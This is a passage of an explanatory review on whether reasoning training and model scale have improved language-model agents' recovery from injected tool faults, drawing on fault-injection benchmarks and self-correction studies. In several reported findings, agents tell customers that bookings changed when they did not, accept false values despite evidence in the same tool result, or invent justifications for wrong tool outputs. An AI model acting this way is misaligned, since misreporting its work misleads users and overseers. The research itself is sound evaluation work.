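# Whether reasoning training and scale have improved error recovery in language-model agents

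## Agents, injected faults and three explanations for better recovery

A language-model agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using software tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format, a surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the model then writes another request or a final reply. Each request is a tool call, and the sequence of calls and results in one run is a trajectory. People use agents to write code, search databases, manage files and make purchases. During this work, services go down, data arrives incomplete, and the models make mistakes. Since 2024 developers have trained reasoning models, which write out extended thinking before they act, and have also kept building larger models. Whether either change has made agents better at recovering from these problems depends a good deal on how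 researchers measure recovery.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a direct flight from Lisbon to Vienna for under €200. The agent calls one tool to search for flights, a second to hold a seat, and a third to pay, which returns a timeout error. The charge may have gone through before the connection dropped, so trying again without checking could charge the card twice. A careful agent looks up recent charges, pays again only if it finds none, and tells the user if the payment service stays down. An agent that recovers poorly repeats the call until it runs out of steps, or reports a booking that does not exist.

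### Breaking tools on purpose

Researchers break an agent's tools deliberately, because waiting for them to fail on their own would make experiments slow and uneven. This technique, called fault injection, comes from the engineering of dependable computer systems, and companies use it on live services to find weak points before customers do. To test agents, researchers usually put a thin layer of software between the model and its tools. The layer passes most calls through unchanged but returns a prepared fault at a chosen step. The researchers then compare what follows with a clean run, in which the agent attempts the same task with no fault.

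Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, built a layer of this sort with four faults. The first raises a timeout, the second removes a tool and reports it as unavailable, and the third rejects the call with an "unknown argument" error, as if someone had renamed a parameter. The fourth lets the call succeed but corrupts the result without changing its format, for example by shifting a number by 20 to 60 per cent or dropping an element from a list. Each fault fires once and later calls behave normally, so the agent can always still reach the goal.

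The corrupted result is a silent fault, which returns a well-formed but wrong result with no error message. The other three are explicit faults, which come with an error message. If the flight search lists a €280 ticket at €180, nothing in the reply marks the price as false, and the agent can catch the error only by comparing the price with something else, such as the amount on the seat hold. Some silent faults are easier to detect than others. A negative stock count, an example from *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), is clearly impossible, while a slightly stale price is plausible.

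Silent faults also occur in real tools. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited scientific tools that biology agents use. In one of their examples, a database returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent presents them as "the records". They confirmed 91 silent failures by hand across 15 tools, including 52 in the database's interface to other programs and 25 in the wrapper code that connects it to the agent. The test cases came from discrepancies already visible in documentation and code, so the count is evidence that such failures happen in ordinary use, but it does not estimate how often.

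Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault clears by itself, so retrying is the right response, while a permanent one requires another route to the goal, if the task has one. Zhu and colleagues combine this distinction with the one between explicit and silent faults in their benchmark, ToolMaze. It gives every model the same prepared fault on the same task.

### The stages of recovery

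Recovery here means reaching the correct outcome after a fault, or stopping and reporting correctly when the fault has made the task impossible. For example, if the only payment service is permanently down, Zhu and colleagues score an agent that says so as successful.

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early study of silent tool errors, lists three stages of recovery: detecting the failure, working out which tool or input caused it, and choosing a remedy. An agent can fail at any of them. An error message reveals the failure and often helps with the later stages, but when a fault is silent, the agent has to detect it without that help.

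Kraishan scores noticing, changing plan and reaching the goal separately, because a pass-or-fail mark cannot distinguish an agent that missed the problem from one that noticed it but found no way around it. To score noticing, a second model reads one tool call, its result and the agent's next words, and judges whether the agent treated the result as a problem. The second model is not told whether a fault was present. An agent counts as changing plan if its next action uses a different tool or different arguments. It counts as recovering if the task ends in the state that the same model reached in a run without faults.

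These measures can give different results, and a difference does not always mean the agent made a mistake. For example, an agent that repeats an identical call after a transient timeout has not changed plan in Kraishan's sense, but it may have been right to retry. Other researchers measure only outcomes rather than stages. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), for instance, defines robustness to faults as accuracy with faults relative to accuracy without them.

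### Self-correction as researchers saw it in 2023 and 2024

When GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, many researchers hoped that a model could improve its answers by rereading them. This hope rested on the plausible hypothesis that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked a model a question, asked it to review its answer and report problems, and then asked the question again with the review included. The model got no outside information. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5 per cent correct to 91.5 after one round of review and 89.0 after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9 to 74.7, and Llama-2, an open model from Meta, from 62.0 to 36.5. GPT-4's figures are based on 200 questions, so its first drop amounts to eight answers. The more convincing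 evidence is that every model they tested ended up lower on both GSM8K and a test of common-sense questions. When GPT-3.5 changed a maths answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced several of these gains to the experimenters' use of the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. GPT-4's score rose to 97.5 per cent with this help, but the gain disappeared without it.

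In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them, and showed that finding them was the bottleneck. They collected 2,186 worked solutions from a Google model, marked the first logical error in each, and asked other models to locate it. GPT-4 did best, at 52.87 per cent, although human annotators with no special expertise almost always agreed about the errors. When the researchers supplied the true location, performance rose on all five kinds of task.

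By mid-2024 this had hardened into something like a consensus. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the literature and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone produced self-correction, outside a few tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check. Correction did work where reliable outside feedback existed, as when a model can run its code and read the error, and after large-scale training for the purpose. (Since then Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, has found across 29 open-weight models that revision without new evidence helps in some settings and harms in others.)

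This view implies that a GPT-4-era agent should have had a reasonable chance of recovering from explicit faults, because an error message is outside feedback, and a poor chance of recovering from silent ones. Sun and colleagues found this weakness with silent faults when they gave GPT-4 and four other models of the time simple arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator, which might return 21 or 205 for (2 + 3) × 5. The models tended to copy the wrong figure, often with an invented justification, and could end up far less accurate than they were with no calculator. A one-line warning that the tool might be wrong helped most of them considerably.

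### Reasoning training and scale

OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI wrote in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that through training o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" and to try a different approach when the current one is not working. This is very nearly the ability that researchers had just found missing in language models. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1 and a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that described the model's training method in some detail.

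The method is reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the later journal version, describe the process for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. The tasks are ones whose answers a program can check, such as a maths problem with a definite result or a coding problem with test cases. For each question the model writes 16 attempts. Each attempt earns a reward for a correct final answer, plus a small formality, a reward for keeping the thinking and the answer in their proper places. The training algorithm then computes how far each attempt stands above or below its group:

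advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Ignoring the formatting reward, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0. The correct attempts get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text of the correct attempts and less likely to produce the text of the others.

This reward gives no explicit credit for checking one's work. Guo and colleagues nonetheless report that the attempts grew longer during training and began to include verification, reflection and exploration of alternative methods. Accuracy on AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

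Making a model larger means giving it more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and usually more text and computing power, during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text. Reasoning training comes after pretraining and doesn't change the model's size. R1 and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary instruct model that answers without an extended thinking phase, were both built from the same base model, so they are a useful matched pair. GPT-4 and a flagship model of 2026 differ in size, data, training and much else, so a gap between them can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

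The early reasoning models also practised different tasks from those agents perform. R1-Zero trained on self-contained problems, and Guo and colleagues state that R1 could not yet use tools such as search engines or calculators. A habit of rechecking algebra might or might not carry over to doubting a flight price. Developers have since combined reasoning with tool use. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as the dominant way of eliciting both reasoning and self-correction. By June 2026, Zhu and colleagues were testing tool-using agents built on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Newer models had followed by the end of that year, so the published fault studies are some months behind the newest models.

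### Three explanations and what they predict

If agents built on newer models finish more tasks in faulty environments, there are at least three possible explanations. Rewarding correct final answers favours all of them, so the training method does not show which is responsible. Injecting faults can help distinguish them, because each explanation predicts a different response to a fault.

Error avoidance is the least dramatic explanation. The newer agent picks the right date, passes the right currency and reads the fare rules properly, so it succeeds more often without handling errors any better. But it cannot avoid a fault that the experimenter triggers. If avoidance is the whole explanation, success should rise on both clean and faulted runs, and the share of clean-run successes that survive a fault should stay roughly the same. Injected faults don't perfectly separate avoidance from recovery,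 because an agent that makes fewer mistakes will also make fewer in the steps after the fault. An agent may also never call the broken tool, which is why Zhu and colleagues compute recovery only over runs in which the agent encountered the fault.

Extra exploration means succeeding through more attempts or more steps, without diagnosing what went wrong. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that several copies of a model debating a maths problem beat a single answer, but when each method was allowed nine responses, debate scored 83.0 per cent and a simple majority vote 88.2. The extra responses accounted for the gain, and the critique added nothing. If this explanation holds under fault injection, an agent should make more tool calls after the fault and improve mainly on explicit faults, where a message prompts another try. The gain should be largest when the fault is transient or a substitute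 tool exists, and it should shrink when both agents get the same number of steps. Silent faults should show little improvement, since nothing prompts a second attempt. On impossible tasks, persistence could even hurt. ToolMaze can partly distinguish blind trial and error from systematic replanning, because its designers list every valid route through each task and can count the calls an agent wastes.

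Self-verification means checking a result against other evidence and correcting it when it is wrong. If this explains better recovery, the gain should be largest on silent faults and remain when step counts are equal. The trajectory should include a check of the suspect value, ideally before the agent buys anything. Agents should also recover from mistakes that someone else has placed in their context. Because an agent that doubts everything would also catch the corrupted price, agents should not constantly raise alarms on clean runs.

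A correct final answer is weaker evidence of self-verification than it seems. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) plant an error in a model's written reasoning and have the model continue from there. The model sometimes points out the inconsistency and repairs it, and sometimes carries on with the original correct reasoning as if the planted error were not there. Both lead to the right answer, so scoring only the outcome cannot distinguish them.

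## How recovery is separated from making fewer errors

An agent that finishes more tasks than its predecessor may be making fewer mistakes, repairing more of them, or both. Its score on ordinary tasks can't show which, but injecting a single fault helps separate the two.

### One score, two abilities

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any error ruins the task. The agent then succeeds with probability p^n. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show how much a small gain in step accuracy increases the length of task an agent can complete. With p = 0.98, an agent has an even chance of completing about 34 steps without an error, and with p = 0.99, about 69.

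The formula leaves no room for recovery. To add it, let r be the probability that the agent repairs an error once it has made one. A step now ends badly only if the agent makes an error and then fails to repair it, so

success = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n

An agent with p = 0.98 and r = 0 succeeds at a 50-step task about 36 per cent of the time. If its developers halved its error rate, raising p to 0.99, its success rate would rise to 60.5 per cent. If they instead left the error rate alone and taught the agent to repair half of its errors, raising r to 0.5, its success rate would also rise to 60.5 per cent, because in both cases one step in a hundred ends in an unrepaired error. The two improved agents could not be distinguished by ordinary test runs scored only on success, however many were run.

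Now an experimenter breaks one of the 50 steps in every run. The first agent never repairs anything, so its success rate falls to zero. The second repairs the fault half the time and still has to get through the other 49 steps, which gives it a success rate of 0.5 × 0.99^49, or about 31 per cent.

All of this assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that the chances of an error and of a repair stay the same whatever has happened earlier in the run. Real agents can do worse or better than this assumption predicts. Sinha and colleagues themselves find that models can become more error-prone once their own mistakes are in the context. GPT-5.5 did better than predicted on *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long chains of requests to simulated web services. It passed 94.9 per cent of the subtasks when it attempted them one at a time. If the subtasks were independent, it should have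 completed about 35 per cent of chains of 20, but it completed 72.7 per cent. Part of the gap arises because the grading skips some checks on the intermediate subtasks. *APIFlow-Bench* attributes the rest to correlation, meaning that a model that handles the early part of a chain tends to handle the later part too.

This is why inferring a recovery rate from scores can be misleading. Fitting the formula to GPT-5.5's two figures would give r ≈ 0.69, a high recovery rate, but the calculation uses no observations of repairs.

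An agent may also repair an error several steps after making it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sketches a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3 per cent chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5 per cent chance of failing irreversibly. If contaminated runs never recover, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If they have a 25 per cent chance of recovering at each step, about six in ten survive. The parameters are illustrative, but the model shows how much can depend on catching an error before the damage is permanent.

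Counting how often agents recover from their own mistakes can't easily separate recovery from task difficulty, because mistakes are more common on hard tasks. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent built on GPT-4 whose file edits eventually succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time overall, but only 57.2 per cent after a failed edit. The failure may have made the next attempt harder, or those edits may have been difficult to begin with. When the experimenter chooses where to inject an error, difficulty no longer determines which runs contain one.

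### Measures of recovery and their traps

The simplest measure is success under fault, the share of runs with a fault that still reach the right outcome. *OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports it for nine flagship models on simulated professional tasks. On average, the models completed 67.5 per cent of tasks in clean runs, 62.6 per cent with explicit faults and 53.4 per cent with silent ones. This measure is useful to a business with unreliable tools, but it mixes recovery with general competence, because an agent that cannot do a task at all also fails it under a fault.

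Dividing faulted accuracy by clean accuracy partly separates recovery from making fewer errors. For the averages above, this ratio is 0.93 with explicit faults and 0.79 with silent ones. However, a weak agent can score higher than a stronger one. An agent that completes 10 per cent of tasks with or without faults scores 1, while one that drops from 80 to 60 per cent when faults are added scores 0.75, even though it completes six times as many faulted tasks.

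Some researchers, including Rabanser and colleagues, also cap the ratio at 1. A fault should not improve performance, but accuracy varies by chance, so an agent that a fault does not affect will sometimes score slightly higher in the faulted runs and sometimes lower. The cap reduces only the high results, so the average of several capped ratios falls below 1. The cap also makes it impossible to rank the agents that reach it.

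The conditional recovery rate works with pairs of runs. For each faulted run the researchers make a clean run of the same task, discard the pair if the clean run failed, and compute the share of the remaining faulted runs that succeed. If C is 1 when the clean run of a pair succeeds and F is 1 when the faulted run succeeds, and both are otherwise 0, then over all pairs

conditional recovery rate = sum of (C × F) / sum of C

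Applied to the two improved agents from the worked example, with every run independent of every other, the measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Fewer errors (p = 0.99, r = 0) | More repairs (p = 0.98, r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| Success under one fault | 0% | 31% |
| Ratio of faulted to clean accuracy | 0 | 0.51 |
| Conditional recovery rate | 0% | 31% |

All three faulted measures distinguish the agents. The conditional rate is 31 per cent for an agent that repairs half of its errors because passing a task once does not guarantee passing it again. This agent would fail about four in ten clean reruns, and it faces a similar risk on the other 49 steps of the faulted run. Even if the fault had no effect, the agent's conditional rate would be 60.5 per cent, and a careless reader would mistake the missing 39.5 points for failed recoveries.

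Researchers can deal with this by repeating the clean runs as well. Kraishan found that two clean runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 per cent of the time, and judged faulted runs against that figure instead of 100 per cent. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a tighter comparison by running the same mid-task state forward with and without a recovery step, such as fetching fresh information or asking the agent to reconsider its plan. Comparing the pairs shows which runs the recovery step rescued and which it spoiled, effects that would partly cancel out in an average success rate.

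Measuring recovery only on the tasks each agent passes in clean runs can distort the comparison when the agents differ in ability. Imagine that a weak agent passes 40 easy tasks in clean runs and recovers on 30 of them, for a rate of 75 per cent. A stronger agent passes the same 40 tasks and another 40 that are hard. It recovers on 32 of the easy tasks and 20 of the hard ones, so its rate is 52 out of 80, or 65 per cent. The stronger agent recovers more often on the tasks the two share, but its overall rate is lower because it also includes the hard tasks.

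*Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) addresses this problem in a study of quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. It distinguishes three measures: a recovery rate over the tasks each configuration passes, a recovery rate over only the tasks both configurations pass, and a success rate over all tasks that counts any task the agent failed in the clean run as zero. The second is the fair comparison of recovery, but it can leave few tasks to compare. Keeping only the tasks that both the 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a model passed left 9 to 20 tasks for a Llama model and 4 to 10 for a Qwen model, depending on the prompt. Three Qwen tasks remained when both versions had to pass under all five prompts.

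### UndoBench and lost acknowledgements

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around the conditional recovery rate. It has 36 workflows in eight business domains, including payments, databases and cloud services, and reserves 12 of the workflows for the final test. Every run with a fault is paired with a fault-free run that uses the same workflow, model and random seed.

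The main fault is a lost acknowledgement, in which the service carries out a request but the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the agent. The timed-out payment for the flight to Vienna, which risked a double charge, may have been an example. To catch such duplicates, Sah and colleagues inspect both the final state of each service and a log of every change. They count a run as a recovery only if the agent meets the goal with no required action missing or duplicated. This is stricter than usual. As Li (2026) points out in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, several earlier studies score recovery by task success alone, so a duplicate doesn't lower the agent's score.

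In the main study, Sah and colleagues tested two small open models from Meta, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have about 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. They ran each model in two software frameworks with three ways of handling errors and 20 seeds, producing 2,880 pairs of clean and faulted runs. The agents succeeded in 83.54 per cent of clean runs and 39.03 per cent of faulted ones. Among the 2,406 pairs with a successful clean run, 1,124 faulted runs succeeded, a conditional recovery rate of 46.72 per cent. No faulted run succeeded where its clean partner had failed, so the ratio measure gives the same figure. Clean runs also varied little by chance, since they always succeeded on eight of the 12 workflows and always failed on one.

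Naive retry, the simplest method, resends the failed call up to three times. It produced duplicate actions in 53.33 per cent of all its faulted runs, and its conditional recovery rate was 42.77 per cent. The second method attaches an idempotency key to each request, a label that lets the service recognise and ignore repeats. Its recovery rate was 53.49 per cent, but only three of the 12 services supported such keys, and the 95 per cent interval for the improvement ran from 0 to 24 percentage points. The third method keeps a local journal of requests but cannot check what the service did with them. Its recovery rate was 43.89 per cent, about the same as naive retry.

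With naive retry, three workflows recovered in every pair that counted, five never recovered, three fell in between, and one had no successful clean runs to condition on. In the five that never recovered, the service did not block repeated requests, so each retry duplicated the action. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which services the benchmark includes, and much less on the model's decisions.

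In a later experiment, Sah and colleagues gave all 12 workflows working server-side protection against duplicates and ran two commercial models on them. Conditional recovery was 97.24 per cent, against 33.20 per cent for the same models when only some services had this protection. Recovery rose because the tools were safer to retry, not because the models had improved. A comparison between models is therefore informative only if they use the same tools and retry rules.

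UndoBench does not settle whether larger models recover better from errors. Sah and colleagues compared the two Llama models on the ten workflows that both could do, so neither was scored on harder workflows than the other. The larger model recovered in 44.50 per cent of pairs and the smaller in 54.17 per cent, but the interval for the difference runs from 27 points in the smaller model's favour to 8 points in the larger's. The interval is wide despite about a thousand pairs for each model because the 20 seeds repeat the same few workflows, and so add much less information than their number suggests.

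The commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had clean success rates of 80.69 and 77.71 per cent, close to those of the small Llama models. With naive retry, their conditional recovery rates were only 21.08 and 21.89 per cent, about half the Llama figure, and they produced duplicates in 65.62 and 51.25 per cent of faulted runs. The intervals for recovery, 3 to 44 per cent for Gemini and 0 to 50 for GLM, are too wide to conclude that newer models recover worse. These results do show that competent, recent models can still do badly after a lost acknowledgement when the software around them retries blindly.

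The timing of the fault mattered more than any difference between models. With naive retry, the commercial models had a conditional recovery rate of 78.44 per cent when the connection failed before the service had changed anything, but only 21.48 per cent when the acknowledgement was lost. The gap was almost the same over the 743 pairs that counted in both conditions, so it did not come from a change in the set of tasks. Because retrying is right in the first case and often harmful in the second, extra exploration alone could look like excellent or terrible recovery, depending on which fault the experimenter chose.

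After the main study, Sah and colleagues added a procedure that checks whether an action has taken effect before repeating it, and tested it with the commercial models on four workflows. After lost acknowledgements, it raised conditional recovery from 43.13 per cent with naive retry to 75 per cent. When the fault occurred halfway through a change, naive retry never succeeded. Checking succeeded in 25.89 per cent of these cases, but all the successes were in one workflow. In another workflow, an interrupted operation left behind a lock file that blocked further work, and the procedure had no means of removing it.

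### Whether the agent could have known

Paired runs show that an agent can do the task, but not that it had any reason to doubt the injected fault. If a flight search returns a false price and nothing else the agent has read contradicts it, the agent isn't ignoring evidence by using that price. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a condition for fault-injection tests. Researchers can claim that an agent relied on a false fact despite evidence against it only if they show that the evidence reached the agent before it first used the fact.

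The main example is an airline booking. The agent asks a tool to change a reservation, and the tool reports success without changing anything. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and only afterwards reads the reservation. In another, it reads the unchanged reservation first and then makes the same false claim. Both runs would get the same score if it were based on the claim, although only the second agent disregarded evidence it already had.

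He and colleagues also set rules for what counts as evidence. It must come from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty one, concern the same item in the same state, and be unaffected by the injection. Combined with what the agent already knows, it must be enough to contradict the false fact. They included a case only after finding a legitimate sequence of actions that would reveal such evidence in time. They then ran five model configurations, each only on tasks it had already solved without a fault, for a total of 1,191 runs with faults.

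The main analysis of the false success report used 141 runs, and the agent accepted the report in 101 of them. Evidence against the report appeared in 44 of those 101 runs, but in only 17 did it appear before the report was first used. In the other 27 it appeared afterwards, and in the remaining 57 runs it never appeared. The error count of 101 out of 141 therefore correctly measures how often the fault spread, but we can learn very little from it about how agents treat evidence they have seen.

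The failures in the 57 runs are not excusable, since the agent could have read the reservation and didn't. GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and accepted the false report in one, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro never read it in 30 runs and accepted the report every time. The models may differ in self-verification, but the habit of checking depended on the interface. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 to 0 out of 115, and the number in which the agent accepted the false report rose from 76 to 115.

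Agents sometimes accepted a false value even when they had the evidence to detect it. In another fault that He and colleagues studied, a reservation's return date was earlier than its outbound flight, and both dates appeared in the same tool result. The agents saw both dates in all 149 runs and accepted the false one every time. Timing seemed to matter more with a fault that changed the option on a shop order. Agents accepted the false option in 15 of 25 runs where the evidence came in time and in 32 of 33 where it came late. He and colleagues treat this comparison as descriptive because the agents' own choices determined which runs had the evidence in time.

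A test scored at the end of the run can also miss these distinctions. Agents stopped endorsing the false success report in 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, but still endorsed it at the end in 14 of the 17 runs where the evidence came first. He and colleagues therefore distinguish between preventing an error, revising a false belief and repairing the damage. An agent that corrects its message to the customer has revised its belief, but any payment or booking it made because of the false report remains in place until the agent reverses it.

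## Successive model generations under the same faults

The most direct way to test whether newer agents recover better is to run old and new models on the same tasks with the same faults. Rabanser and colleagues did this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The oldest are Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

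They used two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. In τ-bench, the agent works as an airline's customer-service assistant and succeeds at a task if the booking database ends in the right state. The researchers kept only the 26 tasks that had passed an earlier check for errors. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code.

In the faulted runs, each call had a 20 per cent chance of triggering a fault. Nine in ten faults were explicit: timeouts, server errors, rate limits or failed connections. The rest were truncated, malformed or empty results. Fault robustness is accuracy in the faulted runs divided by accuracy in the clean runs, capped at 1.

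### A ceiling on fault robustness

Princeton's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists the scores. Averaged over the two benchmarks, fault robustness was 1.00 for eight of the 15 agents and at least 0.95 for 12. Robustness had very little to do with capability. The three least accurate agents, which completed between 17 and 28 per cent of tasks, all scored 1.00. The five most accurate agents averaged 0.99 and the five least accurate 0.95, and nearly all of that difference comes from one model's result on GAIA.

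That model is GPT-5.2. The dashboard's pages for GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 give the following scores.

| Model | Released | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench fault robustness | GAIA accuracy | GAIA fault robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 1.00 | 12.9% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 1.00 | 33.2% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 1.00 | 62.8% | 1.00 |

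GPT-5.2's score of 0.62 means that its accuracy on GAIA fell from 33 per cent to about 21. That is a large drop for 165 questions, although GPT-5.2 was also among the least consistent agents on GAIA without faults. Chance more easily explains the low scores on τ-bench. In an earlier version of the dashboard, Claude 3.5 Haiku had a fault robustness of 0.81 on τ-bench, lower than its predecessor's, but with 26 tasks and an accuracy of 42.3 per cent, that is a loss of about two tasks. In the same version, GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting scored 1.00.

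This ceiling may mean that recovery from explicit faults is largely solved, since models have reliably retried after errors such as timeouts since early 2024. Rabanser and colleagues lean towards this view when they write that models handle genuine technical failures gracefully. But the faults may also have been too easy to separate good recovery from bad, and they acknowledge that their faults cover only part of what agents meet in practice. Either way, the measure gives no evidence of progress, because Claude 3 Haiku was already at the top of the scale.

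The design of the injector favours the view that the test was too easy. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues print, the injector itself retries a faulted call up to three times before it passes any error on, and these attempts succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent would then see only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10 per cent, of the triggered faults, which is about 2 per cent of its calls. (The accompanying text describes the retries as the agent's own, so the code they ran may have differed.)

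At this rate, an agent that makes ten calls per task would meet a fault in about 19 per cent of runs, so it would keep about 81 per cent of its clean accuracy even if it failed every time it met one. If every triggered fault had reached the agent, 89 per cent of these runs would have contained at least one, and a score near 1 would have been impressive. Silent faults were rare. Truncated results, the most likely of the seven fault types to go unnoticed, would have reached the agent in about one call in a thousand.

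For most models, fault robustness stayed about the same across GAIA's three difficulty levels, which is slight evidence of real recovery. Harder questions take more steps and so expose the agent to more faults. If agents had been handling the faults badly, robustness should have been lowest on the hardest questions.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, but that their reliability had improved less than their accuracy. This is limited evidence about recovery, because recovery from faults makes up only one ninth of the overall reliability score. That score is the average of consistency between runs, how well an agent predicts its own success, and robustness, and fault recovery is one of three scores averaged to give robustness. The groups also differ in more than reasoning. The reasoning group includes Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini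 3.1 Pro, while the comparison group includes Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, which are about two years older.

The action counts are more suggestive of extra exploration. Gemini and Claude models took many more actions on the harder GAIA questions, which Rabanser and colleagues call a "try harder" strategy. But the models were responding to difficulty, and nobody has shown that they also take more actions after a fault.

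### Faults that a retry cannot fix

Permanent faults are a harder test. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 830 questions about databases, each with at least two solutions. One calls a single function that returns the answer directly, and the other combines smaller functions. The agent has to search for suitable functions in a library of 4,450. In the faulted runs, the benchmark disables the first relevant function the agent tries but leaves the other solution available. The agent receives a message such as "function_987 is currently unavailable. Please try a different function."

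The last column gives the ratio of faulted to clean accuracy.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the fault | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 64.0% | 38.9% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 42.3% | 23.3% | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 64.1% | 35.3% | 0.55 |

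Every model lost more than a third of its clean accuracy, even though the error message came close to stating what to do. These models come from the same period as the older half of the Princeton list, where scores of 1.00 were common. GPT-4-era agents could therefore get past faults that go away, but they had not solved explicit faults in general.

The agents failed mostly because they didn't find a remedy. In 53 to 66 per cent of the unsuccessful runs, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 only the three relevant functions, so that it didn't need to search, the fault barely hurt its performance. Correct runs took fewer turns than incorrect ones, so persistence didn't obviously help, though harder questions probably take longer whatever the agent does. When the researchers left only irrelevant functions, making the question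 unsolvable, Llama 3.3 often gave up early, while Qwen 2.5 tended to carry on.

The two Llama models allow a small comparison between generations, since they are the same size and come from successive releases in 2024. Llama 3.3 scored 15.6 points higher than Llama 3.1 with the fault and 21.7 points higher on the clean runs. The gain under the fault came mostly from error avoidance rather than better recovery. If Llama 3.3 had kept the same share of its clean accuracy as Llama 3.1, it would have scored about 35.3 per cent under the fault, compared with its actual score of 38.9. So about 12 of the 15.6 points came from being better at the task and fewer than four from losing less to the fault. The difference between the shares of clean accuracy that the two models kept is only about as large as its standard error.

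Wang and colleagues ran only preliminary experiments with reasoning models because detailed tests cost too much, so their results do not extend to the models of 2025 and 2026. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) measures how success changes as fault intensity rises, a sensible way to avoid a ceiling effect, but its agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, so its results do not extend to those newer models either. ToolBench-X, a benchmark of unreliable tools, covers both older and newer models. GPT-4o scored 0.359 on it and GPT-5.4 scored 0.453, according to *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026).

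In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) compared successive models of the same size. They flipped two bits in one randomly chosen parameter of the model to imitate a memory error in the computer running it. When the damaged model produced malformed tool calls, the agent still completed the task in 24.4 per cent of runs with Qwen3.6-27B and 25.9 per cent with the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Recovery barely changed, but the comparison is loose. Malformed calls were far more common in the newer model, and the damage lasts for the whole run, so the agent has to repair its mistakes using the same damaged model that made them.

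### Old and new models on a GitLab installation

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on an isolated but real installation of GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and track problems. Each task describes an incident. The agent must read some files, look through the existing issues, create one new issue, write a report, verify the result, and finish with a short message in a fixed format (JSON). The prompt supplies the exact text of the issue and the report, so the agent only has to carry out the procedure.

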